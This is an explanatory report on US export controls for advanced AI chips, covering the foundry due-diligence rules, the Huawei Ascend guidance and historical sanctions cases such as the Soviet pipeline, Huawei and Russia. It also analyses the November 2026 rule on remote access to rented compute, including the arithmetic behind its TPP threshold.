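The designer's nationality affects how much the factory has to prove. A foundry can't easily tell from a design file what a chip is for, and a customer may lie about it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued in January 2025, therefore created a presumption that any advanced logic chip a foundry or packaging company wants to export is a 3A090.a chip designed or marketed for data centres.

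The presumption doesn't apply to designers that BIS treats as approved or authorised. For other designers, the foundry or packaging company needs evidence to rebut it, such as a count showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Korean start-up and a Chinese one could therefore face different evidence requirements for the same chip at the same plant.

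BIS can also regulate a Chinese company's chip design before any chip is made. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule covers technology as well as hardware, and one clause covers technology that a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau develops for producing a mask, wafer or die. If a Shanghai company uses American software to design a powerful AI chip, the design can itself be a foreign direct product. US law then governs sending the design file to Taiwan, even though the company created the file itself.

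### A Huawei Ascend chip made in China

Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei could design one, have SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, make it in Shanghai, and sell it to a Chinese customer.

Huawei's main Ascend chips are subject to the EAR even when they have never left China. They are powerful enough to meet the item test. They also meet the production test, because SMIC makes them in plants that contain American machines, many of them bought before the controls tightened. The destination test applies worldwide, so it covers chips that stay in China. Huawei is also a footnote 1 company, so even a weaker chip would fall under US law when SMIC delivered it to Huawei.

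Making and delivering the chip would ordinarily have required BIS's permission twice, first when Huawei gave SMIC the know-how to produce it and again when SMIC handed it over. If nobody had that permission, the chip was the subject of a violation before any customer used it.

The violation affects later owners through *General Prohibition 10*, which forbids dealing with an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. "Dealing" includes buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, servicing and using. A buyer who had no part in the original violation can still commit an offence by knowingly taking the item, much as under a law against handling stolen goods.

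On 13 May 2025 BIS applied this to Chinese AI chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that such chips, including specific Ascend models, "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls", and that companies using them might face enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* identifies the models as the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and describes the result as a presumption of a violation. BIS told prospective users to check with their suppliers that it had authorised both the transfer of know-how to the factory and the delivery of the chip, but made an allowance for companies that obtain a chip only to analyse or test it.

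BIS's first press announcement went further than the guidance. It described the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation of US export controls. BIS soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risks of using the chips.

The guidance makes it harder for people to claim that they did not know of a violation, though it did not create a new prohibition. General Prohibition 10 applies only to those who know of the violation or are aware that it is highly probable, and a data centre operator in Malaysia may never have thought about SMIC's machines. The lawyer Lichtenbaum (2025) writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS put "all persons and companies in the U.S. and abroad" on notice that the chips probably involve a violation. An operator who has had this notice and still buys Ascend servers without asking questions has a much weaker defence.

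The operator still has a defence, at least on paper. BIS wrote only "likely", and a presumption in a guidance document is not proof about a particular chip. To punish the operator, BIS would have to show that somebody broke the rules in making or delivering the chips and that the operator had the required knowledge. The evidence about SMIC's production lines and Huawei's deliveries is mostly in China.

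An operator who lawfully bought Nvidia chips can generally keep running them as before without asking anyone's permission. But running Ascend chips with knowledge of an earlier violation is itself an offence under US law, even though those chips have a weaker connection to the United States.

### Controls on Americans themselves

Some equipment falls outside every version of the rule. If a Chinese company builds a cleaning machine for a chip plant from its own technology, in a factory with no American-derived tools, BIS has no jurisdiction over the machine, although it does have jurisdiction over an American who installs it.

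The regulations control certain activities of "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. The older controls concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence. In October 2022 BIS extended the controls to cover support for developing or producing certain advanced chips in China. Support includes shipping goods to the plant, arranging for someone else to ship them, and servicing them there, even if the goods are outside the EAR.

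A Japanese technician can repair a broken cleaning machine at an advanced plant in Shanghai without asking BIS, but an American colleague with the same training needs a licence. In 2023 BIS eased this requirement for individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in partner countries, provided the company doesn't have a Chinese majority owner. This exclusion covers an American employed by a Dutch toolmaker but not one employed by the Chinese plant.

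The same type of control can apply to AI work. Crowell & Moring note that on the day of the Ascend guidance, BIS also drew attention to Americans who support the training of AI models knowing the models are for companies from China, Russia or other arms-embargoed countries. This rests on older controls on weapons and military intelligence, so the controls are more likely to apply to an American engineer who helps a Chinese military contractor than to one who helps a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant.

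Controls on people are easier to enforce than controls on distant machines, because American engineers usually want to be able to go home. But people are also easier to replace than machines. The regulations apply to the engineer rather than the job, so a plant that loses an American can look for someone of another nationality with the same skills.

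## What happened when the United States used such rules before?

A foreign company may be subject to an American export rule and still refuse to obey it. The United States has tried to enforce such rules on a large scale three times: against a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, against Huawei from 2020, and against Russia from 2022. European governments told their companies to ignore the pipeline rule, and the United States withdrew it within five months. The Huawei rule severely damaged the company's phone business, one of the world's largest, for about three years. The rules against Russia had the most support from other governments, but Russia kept buying chips through third countries.

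### The Soviet gas pipeline

In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and cut off its supply of American oil and gas equipment at the end of the month. The Soviet Union was then building a 4,650-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, largely with European equipment and credit.

The pipeline needed 41 compressor stations to keep the gas moving. Companies in Britain, Italy and West Germany had contracts to supply turbines for the compressors, and they were building the turbines around rotors from General Electric. The December controls stopped them from using those rotors. American officials disagreed about how much further to extend the controls. According to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982), the State Department opposed extending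 them to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. The department warned that this would divide the alliance and that the legal authority over licensees was "murky".

On 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the rules to oil and gas equipment from any foreign company that Americans owned or controlled, even if the equipment contained nothing American. The new rule also applied to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences, and to existing contracts. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) points out that a European manufacturer could come under the rule just by paying royalties to an American one.

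The European Community (1982) formally protested on 12 August. It argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, whoever owns it, and that goods and technology have no nationality. According to Cogswell's summary, it also pointed out that American law forbids American companies to support foreign boycotts of friendly countries.

The companies themselves were less defiant. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, a secret assessment from August 1982, concluded that most of them would probably obey if their governments stayed out of it. Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company, was the only one in Western Europe licensed to make the General Electric rotor, and it could produce the 40 rotors the Soviets had ordered without General Electric's help. But the order was worth only $60 million, less than 3 per cent of Alsthom's annual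 sales, and the company did not want to damage its 20-year relationship with General Electric.

John Brown, a British engineering group, faced possible ruin whether or not it delivered its turbines. Failing to deliver would cost it about $250 million, nearly the whole group's net worth. If it did deliver, the US government could blacklist it, and its turbine business depended entirely on General Electric components. The CIA thought John Brown would eventually have shipped the turbines even without an order from the British government.

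France ordered its companies to carry out their contracts. On 2 August Britain announced that it would do the same, under a law that let it block foreign trade rules. West Germany said it had no power to give such an order, but made clear that it approved of the French one. Italy declared that its companies would honour their contracts, while its diplomats assured American officials that the government hadn't yet told anyone to disobey the American rules.

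On 26 August Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, shipped three compressors to the Soviet port of Riga. Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology, and got it that day (Appleton 1984, *Dresser Industries*). By early October the department had issued similar orders against companies in Italy, Britain and West Germany, including John Brown.

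The US government had also begun to retreat, narrowing the first order to oil and gas equipment and technology twelve days after issuing it. Dresser France argued that the order couldn't stop the remaining deliveries in any case, because the company already had all the American technology it needed for the Soviet contract.

Dresser sued in Washington. Judges twice refused to suspend the order, but did not decide whether the United States had jurisdiction over a French company. A Dutch court did rule on a similar claim of jurisdiction. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union, but then refused to deliver them because of the American embargo. On 17 September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, the district court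 in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them.

The court found that none of the grounds on which international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad applied in this case. Sensor was not an American national, because it had been set up under Dutch law. The sale would have no direct and unlawful effects inside the United States. A state can also act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or its creditworthiness, but the court found that the sale threatened neither.

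That last part of the reasoning limits how much the judgment helps companies today. Reagan imposed the pipeline controls for foreign policy reasons, but BIS justifies its chip controls by the military uses of AI. A court that followed the Dutch reasoning would therefore have to decide whether the particular sale affected American security. The answer might differ between a cluster of advanced accelerators and a shipment of hard drives.

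Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their energy purchases, export credits and controls on strategic goods. The French government denied agreeing to any such bargain, although it took part in the studies.

The sanctions may have delayed the pipeline, but nobody could show by how much. In August the CIA expected the new line to reach nearly full volume in 1987, about a year later than it otherwise would have. But the agency also expected the Soviet Union to meet its first deliveries in 1984 through existing pipelines, which had spare capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study for Congress, found it extremely difficult to separate any delay caused by the embargo from the usual delays in large Soviet projects.

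Some of the costs to American companies are easier to identify. Komatsu, a Japanese competitor, took a $90 million sale of pipelaying machines from Caterpillar. A House committee put the total loss at more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs. Appleton cites a lower range of $300 million to $800 million for what a fully successful embargo would have cost. Poland was still under martial law when the sanctions ended.

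### Huawei

By 2020 Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment and one of the three largest phone makers. It designed the Kirin processors in its best phones, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept supplying it because the chips had too little American content to come under US law. The direct product rule of May 2020 brought those chips under US law, and in August BIS extended it to chips that other companies had designed.

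TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after the May rule and shipped its last chips before a deadline in mid-September. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, and North American customers about 60 per cent. Demand from other customers was strong, and TSMC's revenue still rose by about a quarter in 2020. Unlike the French government in 1982, the Taiwanese government did not order the company to deliver.

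Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, instead decided that the rule did not cover its drives and kept selling them to Huawei. The drives were ordinary EAR99 goods, but the rule covered their sale to Huawei because some of the machines Seagate used on the disks' surfaces were made using listed American technology.

Only three companies mass-produce hard drives. Matthew Axelrod, a BIS official, said Seagate's competitors had stopped selling to Huawei because of the rule (quoted in WTTL's *Seagate Fined 300 Million for Huawei Violations*). Seagate then signed a three-year agreement that gave it priority over Huawei's other suppliers. BIS counted 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, covering more than seven million drives (International Trade Insights, *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments*, 2023).

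In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate and its Singapore affiliate $300 million, the largest standalone administrative penalty BIS had ever imposed. BIS valued the drives at about $1.1 billion and estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on them. Even so, Seagate kept the business for a year after its competitors gave theirs up, and the penalty came more than eighteen months after the last sale. Seagate was also easy to punish because it had its operational headquarters in California and could not have operated without American suppliers and customers.

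Huawei had stockpiled chips before the deadline, so the worst effects came in 2021. Its revenue was 859 billion yuan in 2019 and 891 billion in 2020, then fell to 637 billion in 2021. Revenue in its consumer division, which sells phones, fell by half that year. Market researchers put its phone shipments at about 240 million in 2019, 189 million in 2020 and about 35 million in 2021.

The chip rule did not cause all of the fall in Huawei's phone sales. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, so later figures exclude Honor's sales. (Huawei said it sold the brand to save it from the shortage of parts, so the rule was at least an indirect cause of the sale.) Huawei's new phones had also lacked Google's apps since 2019, which hurt sales in Europe but can't explain the collapse in mainland China, where phones don't come with those apps. The timing and the Chinese figures both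 suggest that the loss of chips caused most of the decline.

BIS cut off only some of Huawei's supplies. It let Qualcomm, an American chip designer, sell Huawei processors for older 4G networks but not for 5G. A House committee released documents in 2021 showing that BIS had approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. The suppliers could sell up to that amount, but their actual sales were probably much lower. In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked some licences, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm. Huawei's losses therefore show the effect of losing its most advanced chips while it could still buy many others.

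In August 2023, three years after the cut-off, Huawei had a competitive phone again when it released the Mate 60 Pro, with a new Kirin processor and speeds like those of 5G. The research company TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. That process was older than the one Huawei had lost access to. TSMC had made its last Kirin for Huawei in 2020 with a 5-nanometre process, which packs transistors more tightly.

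Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024, slightly above its 2019 level, although the rule remains in force. The rule set back Huawei's growth by about three years and gave the company a strong reason to develop Chinese suppliers, which it later also used for AI chips.

### Russia

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS applied two new direct product rules to Russia, a general one and a stricter one for military buyers.

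This time Washington had arranged support in advance. BIS exempted exports from the direct product rules if they came from countries that had adopted, or promised to adopt, similar controls. The list began with 32 countries, including all European Union members, Britain and Japan. By April it had 37, including South Korea and Switzerland. A German company that wanted to ship machine parts to Russia therefore dealt with German officials under European law.

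The big manufacturers obeyed quickly. In June 2022 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said global chip exports to Russia had fallen by 90 per cent. But the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions later estimated that Russia imported $2.5 billion worth of semiconductors in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021.

Both figures can be right. Raimondo was describing the first few months, when manufacturers had stopped selling and Russian buyers had not yet found other routes. The annual estimate also covers the months after buyers found those routes, and it includes goods from resellers in countries that had not joined the controls. It measures the value of the goods, so it would rise if Russia paid more for the same chips.

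*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a broader study by Bilousova and colleagues published in January 2024, used Russian customs records of individual shipments to track imports of "battlefield goods". These are items, including chips, that investigators had found in Russian weapons or that Russia needs to make them. In the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported about $8.8 billion of these goods, only 10 per cent less than before the invasion. More than two-fifths of them, by value, came from companies headquartered in the countries that had imposed controls. Most reached Russia through China and other third countries.

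*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) examines the trade from the exporters' side, using monthly data to compare sanctioned products with others. After Russia invaded Ukraine, European, British and American exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, and they rose more for sanctioned products. Ordinary growth in those three economies would not explain that difference. The extra exports made up for only a small part of the fall in direct sales to Russia.

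China and Hong Kong mattered more for chips. The newspaper *Nikkei* searched Russian customs records from the ten months after the invasion for large shipments labelled as American chipmakers' products. About three-quarters had come from Hong Kong or mainland China, many through small, recently founded trading companies.

The detours were expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods it sold to other countries rose by 9 per cent. Some of the difference may be because Russia switched to better models, which also raises average prices in customs data. But if Russia was paying 87 per cent more for the same goods, $1 billion in 2024 bought only what $535 million had bought in 2021. Russia could therefore be importing much less even if its import bill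 has returned to its old level.

The rules on Russia were still in force in August 2026. They made Russia's imports much more expensive, slower to arrive and less reliable. The Russian government, which was at war, was willing to pay the higher prices, at least for the chips that its weapons factories needed.

### Four conditions for success

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from the pipeline and earlier embargoes that trade pressure works only if the United States has a near-monopoly on the goods or if the other suppliers join in. The later cases fit this, but they show that success also depends on how much a seller relies on the American market and how easily its goods can change hands in transit.

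| Condition | Soviet pipeline | Huawei | Russia | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Only partly | Yes, for the best phone chips | No, for most chips | Yes, for the best accelerators |
| Seller depends on the United States | Yes | Yes | Manufacturers yes, many resellers no | Manufacturers yes, many resellers no |
| Seller's government agrees | No, and two ordered delivery | Taiwan did not resist | Yes in 37 countries, no in China | Varies by country |
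| Goods are hard to reroute | Yes, but companies delivered openly | Yes, for custom processors | No | Harder for large clusters than for single servers |

Supply was less concentrated in 1982 than American officials had hoped. Komatsu could replace Caterpillar, and the Soviet Union made smaller turbines that it could have moved from domestic pipelines. The Soviet Union had also responded to an earlier embargo on steel pipe by producing its own. According to Appleton, it made no 40-inch pipe in 1961. The United States embargoed such pipe in 1962–63, and by 1965 Soviet factories were making 600,000 tons a year.

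In 2020 only TSMC and Samsung could make a phone processor as advanced as Huawei's, and both used American machines. SMIC needed three years to produce a weaker substitute. AI compute resembles this case most closely, because few companies can make the leading accelerators, the memory they use, or the lithography machines needed to produce them.

A seller's dependence on the United States strongly affects whether it follows American export rules, but its own government can override that influence. John Brown depended heavily on an American supplier, yet it shipped its turbines within weeks of the British government's announcement. Taiwan never ordered TSMC to keep supplying Huawei. If it had, TSMC would have had to break either Taiwanese or American law, and the United States would have had to decide whether to punish the company that made chips for Apple and Nvidia. In 1982 the United States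 softened its first penalty after twelve days, and the companies it was punishing were much easier to replace than TSMC.

The main governments in the AI supply chain have not forced such a choice on their companies. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines under their own laws, much as the 37 partners did with goods for Russia. Agreement is less certain among the countries that buy the chips, because a government that wants foreign investment in data centres has less reason to police who uses them than Japan has to police its makers of chipmaking machines.

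AI compute looks more like the Russian case when it comes to rerouting. Huawei's Kirin processor was a custom product with one intended user, and TSMC had been making Huawei's chips for years. An Nvidia accelerator is a standard product that thousands of customers want. It leaves the factory in a server that may pass through an assembler, a distributor and a reseller, and the reseller may have no US business to lose. American officials can stop TSMC with a letter, but they have much less leverage over a newly founded trading company in Hong Kong.

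However, a smuggler can supply a laboratory or a small company more easily than a large AI data centre. A missile needs only a handful of chips, so its maker can pay almost any price for them, whereas training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, and a mark-up like the one Russia paid would add another $2.6 billion. The buyer would also need somewhere to run them, with a large power supply and a steady flow of spare parts.

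## Can the rules reach chips already installed abroad or rented remotely?

A Chinese company that wants to use a thousand advanced accelerators can rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Germany and send its training data over the internet, without having to smuggle chips or find the electricity to run them. Until 19 November 2026, US export law mostly allowed this, although the same company would have needed a licence to buy even one of those chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't get the hardware.

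### Why renting out a chip did not count as exporting it

In January 2009 BIS addressed rented computing capacity in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to facts a company has described. It concluded that if a customer used a provider's machines to produce controlled technical data and then sent the data abroad, "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'." The customer might be exporting, but the provider would only be supplying a service, and the regulations mainly cover goods, software and technology. In 2014 BIS took a similar view of software, concluding that a customer who runs a program on the provider's server without downloading it hasn't received an export.

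Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), which summarises these opinions, also describes a 2016 amendment that helps explain their reasoning. Under the amendment, a company can store controlled technical data on foreign servers without exporting it, if it encrypts the data to a set standard. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the password, which lets that person read and keep the technology. By contrast, a customer who logs in to a rented chip receives the results of its computations but no part of the chip itself.

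BIS wrote the opinions for particular companies, years before it controlled AI chips, and never meant them as a full set of rules for cloud computing. They became much more important after the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. From November 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive one advanced server, but it could rent ten thousand accelerators from a nearby data centre without a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces the licence requirement through the later rule changes.

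### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to use the AI Diffusion Rule to limit how many chips could accumulate in most foreign countries, regardless of who would use them. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close allies in Tier 1, such as Japan and Britain, could generally buy chips without a licence. For Tier 3 countries, which included China and Russia, BIS would refuse licences by default. Most countries were in Tier 2, where BIS would approve licences by default, up to a cap.

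The basic cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's power) for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI accelerator of 2023, at about 15,800 TPP each. A buyer could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the country's cap.

Large cloud companies from the United States and Tier 1 countries could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in Tier 2 countries. Those authorised had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in Tier 1 or the United States, and could install no more than 7 per cent of it in any one Tier 2 country. A Chinese company could still have tried to rent a cluster in Tier 2, but there would have been fewer large ones.

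The rule also created a control-list entry for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Through the direct product rule, this entry would also have covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on US-controlled chips. This would have let BIS restrict cloud training without changing its 2009 position that renting out a cluster is not an export. A Chinese company that trained a large enough model on a rented cluster would have needed an American licence to bring the weights home.

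None of this took effect in practice. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American allies.

BIS then left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, but also reassured owners of installed chips. The guidance, as quoted by Holland & Knight, said that "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance "until further notice from BIS". BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The phrase "until further notice" also suggests that BIS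 thought it could order such operators to stop.

The November 2026 rule formally removed the worldwide licence requirement and the entry for model weights. BIS replaced them with a control on who uses the chips.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) follows an executive order in using "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS again gave no prior notice, so companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on a rule that is already in force.

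The main addition is section 744.24, an end-use control, which means the need for a licence depends on how an item will be used. A seller needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips or servers if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in total to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

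This control applies regardless of where the data centre is or where the customer's engineers work. It covers a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary that rents a cluster in Norway, but not a Singapore start-up with Chinese founders and no Chinese parent. It also covers indirect access, such as a Chinese company renting through a broker, if the seller knows about the arrangement. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

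BIS's description of the threshold leaves some doubt about whether to count companies' computing power together or separately. Its preamble refers in one place to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, and in another to power for "an entity" headquartered there. If ten unrelated Shanghai start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same operator, they use about 15.8 million TPP together, which is over the threshold, but only 1.6 million each. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power.

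The rule counts "linked data centers" as one facility, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a cluster between several buildings. Linked data centers are sites that pool their machines over a network, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data. This definition fits a cloud company that runs three sites as a single system, but it fits less well when a customer rents from three unrelated operators and connects the machines itself, because the operators might not know about each other.

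BIS wrote the control to reach chips that are already installed. If an operator bought its chips for German customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence. The requirement applies even if the current owner bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

Section 744.24 also limits the *de minimis* exemption. If a foreign company builds a $50 million computing system containing $10 million of American-made accelerators, the American share is 20 per cent, low enough that the system would normally fall outside US export rules. Under section 744.24, the accelerators inside it remain controlled if someone in the supply chain knows of the restricted use. This provision matters less for accelerators made in Taiwan, because the direct product rule already covers them.

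BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters to companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose business depends on recommendations. It is also hard to police, because the same accelerators can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers often can't see which of these its customer is doing.

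Operators that were supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule also allows 30 days for certain shipments that were already on their way.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips. It also covers transfers within those countries, so a Malaysian operator needs a licence from BIS to sell its installed servers to another company in Malaysia. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

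The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible responses include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system, so a government that ignores what its data centres do may also face limits on its other trade.

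### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, reach the threshold. At $30,000 a chip, they would cost $23 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 334 are needed, and they fit into 42 ordinary eight-chip servers.

The training time doesn't depend on which of these chips the customer rents. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so dividing the threshold by 16 gives the peak speed of the whole cluster on 16-bit numbers:

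12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

Real training runs are slower than this because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the cluster runs at 40 per cent of its peak, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, it performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A run of 10²⁵ operations then takes 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷), or about 33 million seconds. Some developers do much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which halves the time if utilisation stays the same.

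| Size of training run | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The 16-bit run to 10²⁵ takes 309 days at an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent and 514 days at 30 per cent.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company renting just under the American threshold could slowly train such a model, but a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights, would be long out of date before the company finished it.

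Smaller runs can still produce strong models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that does arithmetic at the same speed but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A cluster of 760 H100s would finish the same work in about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes the computing power used for earlier experiments.

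The threshold therefore works better against frontier training than against other uses of rented chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and use them all to run copies of a finished model or many small experiments, since neither use requires the sites to communicate. Training one large model on the same 7,000 chips would be much harder, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly over long distances.

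TPP also measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 700 H100s for three years stays under the threshold but could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, while one who rents 800 for a week exceeds it and could perform only about 2 × 10²³.

### What BIS controls when nothing moves

BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is an export. Section 744.24 still applies to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item. The rule is straightforward for new chips. If Nvidia knows that a Norwegian data centre is buying 1,000 accelerators for a Beijing company, Nvidia needs a licence from BIS before it ships them. American export law has worked this way for decades with equipment that a buyer might use to make missiles or chemical weapons.

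For installed chips, BIS relies on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's use even if the item stays with the same owner in the same room. An operator that begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold has changed its chips' use. BIS can require a licence for that change without deciding whether the Chinese company has received anything. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule does not on its face "entirely upend" the 2009 opinion but "materially narrows" it.

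An operator could object that the use of its chips hasn't changed. A factory machine switched from tractor parts to missile parts does something different, but a cloud server that trains a model for a Korean company in March and for a Chinese one in April does the same work in both months. Its owner might describe the use throughout as commercial cloud computing. BIS would answer that section 744.24 defines the restricted use by who the customer is and how much computing it gets. That is probably enough under the regulations, since BIS writes the definitions. Whether the 2018 Act lets BIS treat a change of customer as a transfer is a harder question, and no court has decided it.

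The argument is weakest for services that began before the rule. An operator that signed up a Chinese customer in 2025 and still serves it has made no new export and no new change of use. This may be why BIS told such operators that they would "face future export restrictions", rather than that they would break the law in February 2027. That threat is serious for an operator that buys new accelerators every year or two, but one that has finished building and earns most of its revenue from a Chinese tenant may decide to take the risk.

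The rule seems to require a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, even though the preamble refers to data centres "wherever located". It would therefore not cover chips that have never left the United States. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is not an export or a reexport, and an in-country transfer can only take place in a foreign country. The table applies the rule to several cases, all after 19 November 2026.

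| What happens | Is a licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five added countries |
| An American cloud company buys them for the same purpose in Malaysia | No, if the seller reports it | US-headquartered buyers are excluded |
| The American company buys them to rent to a Beijing company | Yes | The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement |
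| A Frankfurt operator starts renting 1,000 installed H100s to a Beijing company | Yes | The operator has changed their use |
| The Frankfurt operator rents out only 500 | No | They total 7.9 million TPP |
| The Frankfurt operator had been renting out all 1,000 since 2025 | Yes, by 17 February 2027 | Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions" |
| A Virginia operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company | Apparently not | There is no export, reexport or in-country transfer |

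The last row is odd because the United States has far more power over an operator in Virginia than over one in Frankfurt, yet its new rule seems to bind only the Frankfurt operator.

### Were earlier deployments legal?

The claims about data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster, but they matter a great deal to operators. If the original delivery of the chips broke the law, General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows about the violation from using, servicing or financing them. An operator's main protection would then be the May 2026 reassurance, which BIS can withdraw at any time.

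The licence requirement of November 2023 is the most obvious basis for calling some earlier deployments illegal. BIS describes it as covering chips "for" companies headquartered in China. On a narrow reading, a chip is for the company that takes delivery of it. On a broad reading, it could also be for a Chinese company if a Malaysian operator bought it to rent to that company.

The broad reading is hard to reconcile with what BIS had told the industry since 2009. Wiley's lawyers write that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from providing this kind of access, and Latham & Watkins says that Chinese companies were generally free to use the chips remotely. BIS itself calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", which would not have been needed if those controls had already covered rented chips.

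However, some deployments look more like disguised purchases than cloud services. If a Chinese company chooses the chips, prepays for them through a long contract and has exclusive use of them for their whole working life, the operator's ownership means very little. The 2009 advisory opinion covers only the facts that BIS considered, which involved a provider selling capacity to a customer. BIS would have a reasonable case against such an operator, but a poor one against an ordinary cloud company with some Chinese customers.

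### The Remote Access Security Act

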